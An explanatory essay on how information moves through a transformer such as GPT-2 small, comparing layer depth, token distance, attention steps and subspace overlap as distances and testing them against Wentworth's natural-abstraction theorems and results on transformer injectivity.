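# Layer depth, token position and the residual stream as notions of distance in transformers

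## How a transformer passes information, and four ways to measure how far it travels

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text in pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and revises those lists in a series of layers until the last layer yields a prediction of the next piece. Information moves during this process, because what the network computes about one word in an early layer affects what it computes about another word in a later one. It is hard to say how far the information has moved, because a transformer has no physical layout in which to measure distance. The question matters to people who study abstraction, because some of them argue that a good abstraction is the information about one part of a system that still matters far away from it, and therefore need a definition of "far away".

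### The forward pass

The worked examples below use numbers from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is far weaker than current models, but it has only 12 layers and about 124 million learned weights, so a researcher can examine every part of it on one consumer graphics card. It is a decoder-only transformer, which produces text from left to right. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in this type of model.

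GPT-2 first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. An embedding matrix supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each token. GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text, so two occurrences of "cat" start with slightly different vectors. Many later models omit this second vector and encode position during attention instead. The model then keeps one 768-number vector, called the residual stream, at each token position.

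Each of the 12 layers changes the residual stream twice, first through 12 attention heads that work in parallel and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The heads and MLPs are the model's components. A component "reads" when it multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix of learned weights, and it "writes" when it adds its result back to the vector.

The model applies a normalisation step, LayerNorm, before every read. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Analysts can merge everything except the division into the reading weights, because the rest is a fixed linear operation. As Wang (2026) notes in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the division is the exception because it leaves one scaling factor per position that varies with the input. The same write therefore has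 less effect on the read at a position where the rest of the vector is large.

An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$ it computes a query, a vector of 64 numbers, from the residual stream there. From position $i$ and every position before it, it computes a key and a value, also of 64 numbers each. The match between query and key fixes how much weight position $j$ receives:

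$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

The softmax function turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, expands the result to 768 numbers with an output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these are separate, which will matter in the example below.

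The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It stops attention heads from reading later positions, so information travels only forward through the text, as it does upward through the layers.

An MLP has no access to other positions, so all information that moves between positions goes through attention heads. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron measures how far the vector at its position points in one direction, passes that number through a non-linear function, and adds a second direction to the vector, scaled by the result. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

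### A running sum

Since components only ever add to the residual stream, its content at any depth is a plain sum. For the vector that layer $\ell$ receives at position $i$, Wang gives

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c\ \text{before}\ \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the embedding of the token, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ the position vector, and $\Delta_c(i)$ whatever component $c$ wrote at position $i$. The equation is exact. Researchers number layers from 0, so a head in layer 7 of GPT-2 small receives a sum of 93 terms: two from the embeddings, 84 from earlier heads and 7 from earlier MLPs.

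The residual stream is a sum, and nothing in it marks which layer added each term. A write from layer 0 remains in layer 11 unless a component cancels it by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Because writes persist, Elhage and colleagues can multiply an early component's write matrix by a late component's read matrix and treat the product, which they call virtual weights, as a direct connection between the two.

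Every term also has the same index $i$, so the vector at one position contains information about another only if an attention head has moved it there. The sum is exact, but the network as a whole is not linear, because each $\Delta_c(i)$ results from a softmax or a non-linear neuron acting on the vectors below it.

All these writes share only 768 dimensions, while a single MLP has 3,072 neurons. Components can still avoid interfering with one another by using different subspaces, or sets of directions within the 768. A head's output spans at most 64 dimensions. A later head picks up that output if the directions it reads include the ones the earlier head wrote to.

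### The induction circuit

One small mechanism illustrates all of this. A language model given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" will tend to continue with "sat". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) attribute this to pairs of attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, these heads make B more likely when A appears again.

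Each word counts as one token, as does the full stop, and positions start from 0. The first "cat" is at position 1, "sat" is at position 2, and the second "cat" is at position 8, where the model predicts the next token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends one step back, to position 1, and writes a mark into the residual stream at position 2. The mark amounts to "the preceding token was *cat*".
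2. In a later layer, an induction head at position 8 forms a query from the current token, "cat". The key at position 2 contains the mark, so query and key match and position 2 receives most of the attention weight.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at position 2, "sat", into the residual stream at position 8. That raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

The copied word's content moves to position 8, while the mark affects only where the second head attends, through that head's keys. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. The mark must be in place before the second head computes its keys, so the circuit needs at least two layers.

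Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in toy models with two layers and no MLPs. When they fed one of these models a string of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places, so the heads did not depend on the statistics of English. The evidence for larger models is less direct. MLPs make the full mechanism much harder to determine from the weights, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head in these models by its behaviour on repeated random sequences.

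Wang identified the heads in GPT-2 small with a test of this kind. Each prompt consists of a start token, 128 random tokens, and an exact copy of those 128. The five heads that show the induction pattern most strongly are L5H1 (layer 5, head 1), L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. The previous-token head is L4H11.

Wang also disabled heads by freezing their output at its average, and measured how much of the model's advantage on the second block disappeared. Freezing the five induction heads removed 60.8% of it, while freezing L4H11 alone removed 1.9%. Freezing a group of thirty heads that contains all six removed 94.7%. Wang interprets this pattern as a sign of redundancy, in which other heads make up for much of the loss when one is disabled. The route from L4H11 to an induction head is still usable as an object to measure, but it is only part of how GPT-2 copies.

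### Four measurements of one transfer

Take the mark that L4H11 writes and an induction head that uses it, and ask how far apart the two events are.

The simplest measure of distance is the number of layers crossed. L4H11 is in layer 4 and the induction heads are in layers 5, 6 and 7, so the mark crosses one, two or three layers.

Distance can also be measured in tokens. In the cat sentence, the mark is at position 2 and the reader is at position 8, so the distance is six tokens. In Wang's test, the current token last occurred 128 positions earlier and the mark is one position after that occurrence, so the distance is 127 tokens.

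A third measure counts the attention steps along a path. An attention path runs from a position at one layer to another position at a later layer, and each step either changes position through attention or stays in place. When L7H10 reads the mark, the mark stays in place through layers 5 and 6, and then one attention step connects it to the later position. The count is one whether the gap is 6 tokens or 127. Counting from the original "cat" at position 1 gives two, because the previous-token head makes the first step.

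The last measurement ignores the text and compares weights. If $W$ is the matrix through which one component writes and $R$ the matrix through which another reads, their coupling coefficient is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is zero when the reader picks up nothing of what the writer can write. For two components with randomly oriented subspaces, $C^2$ averages 1/768 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. A high value means that the two are close. Among all the heads that could feed the keys of the five induction heads, Wang found, L4H11 ranks first for every one of them.

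Side by side, for two readers and two texts:

| | L4H11 to L5H1, Wang's test | L4H11 to L7H10, Wang's test | L4H11 to L7H10, cat sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers crossed | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tokens crossed | 127 | 127 | 6 |
| Attention steps from the mark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap of write and read subspaces | first in rank | first in rank | first in rank |

This comparison is an illustration based on Wang's heads and test, with the cat sentence added, and is not one of Wang's results. It still shows that the measures give different results. Changing the reader changes the layer count but not the token count, and changing the text does the reverse. The transfer in Wang's test is long in tokens, spanning about half of the prompt. But it is as short in attention steps as a transfer between two positions can be, and no other head overlaps more with the reader's keys.

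The four measures compare different kinds of things. Layer depth is measured between two layers, and token distance between two positions. An attention path connects a position at one layer to a position at another. Subspace overlap is measured between two components, and it doesn't depend on the text or where in the text they act.

### What a metric requires

Mathematicians have a strict notion of distance, the metric. It assigns a number, zero or greater, to every pair of points in some set, and it must satisfy three conditions for all points $x$, $y$ and $z$:

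- $d(x,y) = 0$ only when $x$ and $y$ are the same point, and always then;
- $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$, which is symmetry;
- $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct way.

By these definitions, the number of tokens between two positions meets every requirement for a distance. The number of layers is a valid distance between layers but not between components, because it puts two different heads, L7H2 and L7H10, at distance zero. The number of attention steps is not symmetric, because information can move from position 2 to position 8 in one step, but the causal mask prevents it from moving back.

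Overlap behaves least like a distance. Even if we invert it, for example as $1 - C$, so that a small number means near, it depends on which component writes and which reads. It can also violate the triangle inequality. One head may write exactly what a second reads, and the second may write exactly what a third reads but in different directions, so that the third reads nothing the first writes.

A measure that fails the test may still be useful. Driving time in a city with one-way streets is not symmetric, but people still plan their days by it. Passing the test also means little by itself, since the token count between two positions is the same in both directions even though information can travel in only one. An argument about what survives at a distance may need only something looser than a metric, perhaps just an ordering in which some parts of the network lie beyond others.

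Which of these four measures, if any, gives "far away" a usable meaning inside a transformer? If information survives over a distance measured that way, is that evidence that an internal feature (a property of the input that the network represents) is a natural abstraction?

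## What natural-abstraction arguments require of a distance

Whether any of those measures is suitable depends on what the argument uses distance for. The argument comes mainly from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who has worked on it since about 2020. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that short summaries of the world can omit nearly all physical detail and still support good predictions, and that very different learners, human or artificial, end up using the same summaries. For example, people who work with a spinning gear track its speed and perhaps its temperature, but not the thermal motion of individual atoms. Under the hypothesis, an AI system wouldn't track that motion either.

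Some everyday evidence suggests that concepts converge. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings before they heard it. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks.

Natural-abstraction arguments use distance to explain why different observers would keep the same information. A mouse running from a cat has no use for the movement of each hair, because noise drowns out those small effects before they reach the mouse. Information about the cat's position and direction does reach it. The same information reaches any other observer at that distance, which has reason to keep it whatever its goals. Wentworth has formalized this idea in several ways, and the requirements for applying them differ.

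### Information at a distance

The most literal version of the argument requires nearness to be specified in advance. Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives each variable $X_i$ a set $Z_i$ of "nearby" variables and defines the abstraction as the information about $X_i$ that matters outside that set. Choosing $Z_i$ is easy for physical systems. Two patches at opposite edges of a photograph, or two transistors at opposite ends of a chip, count as far apart because any influence between them passes through many layers of other variables.

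*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) replaces the list of neighbours with a chain. The name comes from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The original message $M_0$ and the later ones $M_1, M_2, \dots$ form a Markov chain if each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The theorem is that, along such a chain, information about $M_0$ is in the limit either lost or passed on perfectly.

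The proof uses mutual information, $I(M_0;M_n)$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $M_n$ reduces uncertainty about $M_0$. No step in a Markov chain can add information about the start, so

$$I(M_0;M_1) \ge I(M_0;M_2) \ge I(M_0;M_3) \ge \dots \ge 0$$

A finite quantity that never rises and cannot go below zero must converge to a limit. Near that limit, each further step loses almost nothing, so later steps pass on the remaining information almost perfectly.

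Small losses add up quickly. If each player repeats a yes-or-no answer and gets it wrong 1% of the time, the first repetition carries 0.92 bits about the original answer and the hundredth carries about 0.013 bits.

The theorem also identifies what carries the surviving information. Let $f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_n)$, the probabilities that someone who sees only $M_n$ should assign to the possible original messages. The key step, as Leon Lang sets out in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, is that $M_1$ and $M_2$ hold the same amount of information about $M_0$ exactly when $f_1(M_1) = f_2(M_2)$ in every case that can occur. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In the game, the length of the message might satisfy such a constraint even when the words do not.

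The equality may hold only in the limit, since many unreliable copies can together carry information as far as one reliable copy. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, each with an independent random error of standard deviation $\sigma$, throws the original away, and does the same with every new piece. No string exactly matches its parent, but the average length changes less with each generation because more independent errors cancel. In the limit, the average still gives the original length with an error of standard deviation $\sigma$.

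In a physical system the chain comes from Markov blankets. A blanket is a set of variables that splits the rest of the system into two sides, which are independent once the blanket's values are known. Nested blankets, each separating all the earlier ones from the later ones, form a Markov chain. Around a hot toaster, successive layers of air can serve as the blankets, and the toaster's temperature is the message. For a sealed box of gas, Wentworth uses the state of all the molecules at successive times, and the information that survives is the energy, molecule count and volume. Physical systems have such layers because influence travels locally, but the theorem applies to any nested sequence "which we please", so a different choice of blankets may give a different abstraction.

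In a long 2023 critique of this research, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner warn against reading too much into the theorem. It puts no limit on how much information survives. A chain that copies everything without error satisfies it, and then the "summary" is the entire original message. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that $f_n$ is small or easy to interpret. Most detail is lost in the physical world, but that is a fact about physics that the theorem doesn't establish.

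### Redundancy without a chain

Later versions start instead from the fact that one can estimate the gear's speed from any small patch of its metal. They require a division of the system into parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$, which don't have to be ordered, and the joint distribution of those parts.

Wentworth's resampling definition, from 2022, describes a procedure. Take a state of the system, pick one part, discard its value and draw a new one from its distribution given all the others. Then do the same with another part, many times over. Call the initial state $X^0$ and the state after very many steps $X^\infty$. The amount of redundant information is

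$$I(X^0; X^\infty)$$

Resampling a patch of the gear preserves its speed, because the other patches determine that speed, but it does not preserve the jitter of a single atom. In a finite system with noise everywhere, even the speed would slowly drift, so the definition assumes a very large number of parts.

The test is too lenient because information needs only two copies to pass. In a system made of pairs of identical variables, everything counts as redundant. A stricter version redraws several parts at once, so that only information with many copies survives.

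The resampling definition was also meant to cover the Telephone theorem's summaries. If the parts group into nested blankets, resampling one part disturbs at most one blanket and does not affect the far end of the chain. Any information that persists along the chain should then be a function of the redundant information, regardless of the choice of blankets. When Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed this argument, it was still a sketch, and they were not sure it could be turned into a proof.

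Wentworth's work on minimal latents, also from 2022, derives redundancy in another way. A latent is a variable that isn't observed directly but helps explain those that are. It is minimal if it makes all the parts independent of one another and every other latent that does so contains its information. All the parts but one, taken together, also make the parts independent, so they contain the minimal latent's information no matter which part is left out.

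### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell combine the two ideas. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over the parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ if it satisfies two conditions. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy requires that one can still recover $\Lambda$ after leaving out any one part. With $H$ for the uncertainty that remains, in bits, and $\epsilon$ for a small tolerance,

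$$H(\Lambda \mid X_{\neq j}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j$$

*Natural Latents* uses a stronger form, $H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \epsilon$, in which each part alone approximately determines $\Lambda$. With only two parts, the two forms are the same, because leaving out one part leaves only the other. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. An observer can determine it from any one chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in another.

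The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. With two parts, this holds because whatever both parts reveal is information they share, and a mediator has to contain all the information they share. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates between the two batches of flips. The second batch reveals the first majority almost perfectly, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, so by the theorem the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a separate proof of the same theorem.

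The result bears on whether two minds can share a concept. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Her latent must be natural because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since conditioning on either trivially makes the pair independent. Alice's latent must then be a function of each. The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$.

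Wentworth and Lorell had to repair a related piece of the theory. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), they argued that if a latent is approximately redundant over two parts, it remains approximately redundant after being resampled from one part alone, with a bounded increase in error. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found counterexamples, including a family in which the error ratio grows without limit. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". At the end of October 2025, Lorell published a replacement that measures error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, though he was unsure whether this was the right measure to adopt throughout. The theorems about Alice and Bob do not use the failed result, because they require each part to determine the latent almost exactly.

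### Where distance is still needed

| Version | What someone must supply | Need for "far away" |
|---|---|---|
| Information at a distance | a set of neighbours for each variable | explicit |
| Telephone theorem | a chain, usually of nested blankets | position along the chain, in the limit |
| Resampling | a division into very many parts | none in the definition |
| Minimal latent | a division into parts | none in the definition |
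| Natural latent | a division into two or more parts | none in the definition |

Wentworth and Lorell say that they usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but that the mathematics does not require it. In practice, distance matters when looking for parts that satisfy the conditions, because separation makes the mediation condition plausible. For example, chunks of gas are nearly independent given the temperature only if they are far enough apart. Molecules near a shared border have recently collided, so their states are related in ways that temperature does not account for.

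Strong redundancy also depends on the size of the parts. A single atom is not enough to tell a dog from a cat, so "dog" fails strong redundancy over atoms, although it may pass over larger chunks or strands of DNA. Similarly, with 1,000 rolls of a biased die, a single roll gives little information about the bias, while 500 rolls give a good estimate. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* therefore recommends grouping the rolls into two or three chunks. This is sensible for dice because the rolls are interchangeable and nearly any grouping gives the same answer, but in most systems the answer depends on which parts are grouped together.

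### The choice of variables

Chan, Lang and Jenner count dependence on the choice of variables among the main gaps in the theory. Every definition presupposes some set of variables, and seemingly harmless changes to that set, such as adding copies of a variable or merging several into one, can alter the result.

Their most telling example is a pair of particles on a line, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. The side the pair is on is redundant information, because it can be worked out from either particle's position. But a physicist can equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the vector from one particle to the other. The side can then be worked out from the centre of mass but not from the vector, so it is no longer redundant, even though the particles have not moved.

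Suppose a pair of particles is centred at +10 or −10 with equal probability, and each particle has an independent, normally distributed offset with a standard deviation of 1. The two positions have almost exactly one bit of mutual information, while the centre of mass and the separation have none. The side the pair is on, +10 or −10, is a natural latent over the two positions, but the only natural latent over the centre of mass and the separation is a constant.

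Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the Telephone theorem concerns only infinite distance, while useful abstractions belong to some finite range. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away, even though noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and natural latents partly address it. If part of the state stays constant over $T$ steps of a Markov chain while the rest is thoroughly scrambled, the constant part is approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last. This result doesn't need an infinite limit, but someone still has to choose $T$.

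He also accepted a third objection, that information theory doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. A well-encrypted message can contain all the information in the original but be useless to anyone without the key. For a claim about concepts that minds actually share, the relevant quantity is usable information, meaning what a limited reader can extract.

In reply, Wentworth maintained that the local and causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to "slice it up" into variables. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and that a creature's senses would not mix them that way. People can still describe each patch however they like. This is harmless because re-encoding one patch by itself, without loss, does not change the information it shares with the others.

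The critics were not persuaded by this reply. Physicists routinely and reasonably describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, yet every one of those variables mixes distant particles. It is also not obvious that a rule against mixing can allow small local changes and forbid large ones, because a long series of changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to one that involves the whole system. I think the reply still has force for ordinary physical objects, where nearly everyone's senses start from the same local patches, but it only gives a reason to prefer some variables and doesn't prove that only one choice is allowed.

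### What is left of the reply inside a network

A transformer's computation has no spatial layout. The chip that runs it does, but an engineer can move the computation to different hardware and get the same result. Wentworth's appeal to locality therefore doesn't apply, but his appeal to causal structure partly does. Layers run in a fixed order, and token positions exchange information only through attention, so layers and positions could each divide the computation into parts that nobody chose with a particular feature in mind.

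Within a single residual-stream vector there is no such help. Take any rotation $Q$ of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. Replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $QW$, and every matrix $R$ that reads from it with $RQ^{-1}$. The virtual weights between any two components stay as they were:

$$(RQ^{-1})(QW) = RW$$

Before the rotation, an analyst has to move some of LayerNorm's steps into the model's weights. The subtraction of the mean moves into the weights that write to the residual stream, and the learned scale and shift move into the weights that read from it. LayerNorm then only divides the vector by a number proportional to its length, and a rotation doesn't change that length. The rotated model gives the same outputs for every text, but each of the 768 numbers is now a mixture of the old ones.

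This makes the two-particle objection harder to answer than it was in physics. Two entries of the vector can represent the two positions, and a rotation can turn them into a centre of mass and a separation. A physicist can argue that positions are more fundamental, but nothing in the model's behaviour favours one set of axes for the residual stream over another. By contrast, an arbitrary rotation of the MLP neurons would change the outputs, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

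### Five tests

The following tests apply to any claim that a feature is a natural abstraction because information about it survives across some distance. They are an inference from the theorems in the works above and the objections to them, as none of those works offers a checklist for networks.

1. The researcher fixes the parts before looking at the feature. Anyone who may choose the axes afterwards can make redundancy appear or disappear, as with the two particles.
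2. The parts form a Markov chain, or a blanket separates them. Otherwise information can reach the far part by a side route, and its arrival there does not show that the stages in between preserved it.
3. Some information actually disappears along the way. A chain that copies everything satisfies the Telephone theorem, so the survival of one feature means little unless other information about the start fails to survive.
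4. The answer stays the same when someone rewrites the weights without changing the function that the network computes. Rotating the residual stream is the simplest case.
5. An arbitrary stored bit fails. If a coin flip that the network merely keeps in memory would qualify, the construction cannot distinguish an abstraction from storage.

The last test requires more than the mathematics of natural latents provides. The result of a coin flip, recorded in two otherwise unrelated parts, satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly. In a similar stock example from this literature, Alice draws random green and purple lines, and Bob copies only the green ones and adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are then a natural latent between the two pictures. One reader objected that randomly drawn lines are hardly a natural abstraction. Another replied that it is the pair of pictures that is arbitrary,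 and that the lines would be well worth knowing about if a whole school of painters had copied the green ones and their work hung in the houses of one social group.

On that answer, a latent is only as interesting as the parts it connects. A division of a transformer would have to pick out parts that share information because of regularities in the model's training text. But parts can also share information because the model copies it between them, even without any such regularity.

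## Layer depth as distance

Of these measures of distance, layer depth comes closest to supplying the Markov chain that the Telephone theorem needs, because layers run in a fixed order. Skip connections let a head in layer 7 read what a head in layer 4 wrote, but this doesn't break the chain as long as each link is a full state, meaning the residual-stream vectors of all token positions at one layer.

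### The chain of full states

Write $S_\ell$ for the full state that layer $\ell$ receives, so that $S_0$ consists of the embeddings. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the update as

$$\hat S_\ell = S_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(S_\ell)), \qquad S_{\ell+1} = \hat S_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat S_\ell))$$

The Markov property follows directly:

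1. Training is over, so the weights are constants and $S_{\ell+1}$ is a function of $S_\ell$ alone.
2. Anyone who knows $S_\ell$ can compute $S_{\ell+1}$ exactly. Learning $S_0, \dots, S_{\ell-1}$ as well would not change the answer.
3. Therefore $P(S_{\ell+1} \mid S_\ell, \dots, S_0) = P(S_{\ell+1} \mid S_\ell)$, which is the definition of a Markov chain.

The skip connection is the bare term $S_\ell$ in the first equation. It carries earlier writes around the components of layer $\ell$, but those writes still pass through every intermediate state. In the induction circuit, L7H10 reads what L4H11 wrote, which is still part of $S_5$, $S_6$ and $S_7$, and layer 7 can access layer 4 only through these states.

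The vectors at a single position do not form such a chain, because attention brings in information from other positions. In the second block of Wang's test, where the tokens are random, a position's vector in $S_0$ depends only on the current token and its position, so it contains no information about the next token. After the induction heads write to it, the vector contains the next token's identity. Its information about the text has increased between two layers, which cannot happen along a Markov chain that starts from the text. Restoring the chain requires including the vectors at all earlier positions, but not later ones, because the causal mask hides them.

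### Where information could disappear

In the telephone game the players make random errors. A transformer makes none, since the text fixes every state (the random choice of an output token comes after the last layer). The information lost in one layer is therefore

$$I(S_0;S_\ell) - I(S_0;S_{\ell+1}) = H(S_\ell \mid S_{\ell+1})$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the earlier state once the later one is known. It is zero unless two different states lead to the same next state. Suppose a network receives one of four texts with equal probability, which is 2 bits of information. If a layer maps two of the texts to the same state, 1.5 bits remain. All 2 bits remain if the four states stay distinct, even if they are very close together.

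Individual components can give the same output for different inputs. LayerNorm gives practically the same output for a vector and for twice that vector, and an attention head can compute the same average from many different sets of values. A transformer is therefore not invertible on arbitrary vectors, as *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out. But a model only receives vectors that come from texts. There are finitely many texts up to a given length, and their states are isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more, so information is lost only if two of those points coincide.

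### Why different texts stay apart

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a transformer language model is injective, meaning that any two different texts produce different vectors at their last token position. The theorem covers decoder-only models with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. It assumes that the building blocks are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the non-linear function in GPT-2's neurons satisfies. It also assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

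The proof goes as follows.

1. Fix two texts and treat the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set is like a curve on a sheet of paper, which a randomly placed point misses with probability one.
3. One choice of weights that separates the texts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If they differ in the last token, let the last vector be just the embedding and position vector. If they differ earlier, let one attention head look almost entirely at the first difference and copy the token there.
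4. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so random initial weights avoid the exceptional sets of all pairs at once.
5. A gradient-descent step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training therefore has probability zero of reaching an exceptional set.

The result extends to the full state at any layer. The last vector is a function of that state, so if two texts had the same full state at layer 5, they would also have the same state at every later layer and the same last vector. Exceptions arise only if someone builds them, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding.

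Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair among 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed research corpus and Python code, about 5 billion pairs in all. No pair fell within the collision threshold of 0.000001 in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. For a harder test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten texts with the closest vectors and compared the results. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 small and a small Gemma model from Google.

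The paper's algorithm, SipIt, uses the theorem to recover a text from the full state at one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until the computed vector matches the observed one. In a test on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

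### What this does to a Telephone argument

Nikolaou and colleagues do not discuss abstraction, but their theorem and Wentworth's together imply that the chain of full states loses no information about the text over any finite number of layers. A text of 128 tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary contains about 2,000 bits, and so does the full state at every layer.

The Telephone theorem therefore holds for this chain only in the trivial form that Chan, Lang and Jenner warned about, in which the entire message survives. The result of a coin flip mentioned in the prompt, or a stray double space, survives as completely as the prompt's topic. The survival of a feature's information to the last layer is therefore no evidence that the feature is a natural abstraction.

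*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to the last-token vector at each layer separately. Once attention has run, the vector at one position identifies the whole text up to that point and so determines everything computed from that text. The vectors at a single position are then technically a Markov chain as well, but only in the sense that a car's unique serial number "contains" its history. The network still uses all the earlier positions to compute the next layer's vector.

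### Making the chain forget

Recovering a useful Telephone argument requires a different definition of the information in a state. One option is to account for the limited precision with which computers store numbers. The theorem treats weights and vectors as exact real numbers, and von Strauss notes that it does not cover low-precision training or gradient clipping. He ran 100,000 texts through Llama models and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in the usual 16-bit format and found no collisions. He also found none after rounding the last-token vectors to 8 bits per number. When he rounded them to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in its deeper layers.

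Some long texts must share a last-token vector at 16 bits too. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which can carry about 16,000 bits, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold only 12,288. A random sample will hardly ever contain two such texts, however. The full state, by contrast, has enough room, because it can hold 12,288 bits at every position and needs fewer than 16 for each new token. Judging by collisions between last-token vectors would therefore overstate how much information the chain of full states loses.

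A second problem with rounding is that it acts on each of the 768 numbers separately, so rotating the residual stream changes which texts merge, even though the rotated model computes the same function in exact arithmetic. Von Strauss also rounded only copies of the vectors, after an ordinary run. These copies need not form a Markov chain, because each layer of the model used digits that the rounding later removed. Rounding at every layer during the run would restore the chain but would change the model.

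Researchers can also add random noise to every state. The chain can then lose information about earlier states, and noise of equal size in all directions does not depend on the choice of axes. But the model itself runs without this noise, so researchers have to choose how much to add. Small amounts accomplish nothing, because SipIt still recovers the exact text if the disturbance at each position is less than half the smallest gap between candidate tokens.

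The size of the noise also needs a scale. Doubling the embeddings and everything that components write to the residual stream doubles every vector in it. LayerNorm cancels the change, apart from a tiny constant in its denominator, so the outputs stay the same while noise of a given size matters half as much. The vectors also grow longer with depth in ordinary models. In Llama 3.1 8B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction would make the closest pair of vectors in the first layer almost impossible to tell apart, while the closest pair in the last layer could still be distinguished 99.9% of the time. This does not show that the last layer preserves information better, because the gaps stayed roughly constant across layers when von Strauss divided them by the average length of the vectors. Noise should therefore be proportional to the length of the vectors, though the proportion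 remains a free choice.

The third possibility is to count only usable information, such as what a linear classifier or a later layer can extract. The Telephone inequality then no longer holds, because a layer can make information easier to read. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They did not measure usable information under that name, but a quantity that can only decrease from layer to layer could not rise and then fall as performance did.

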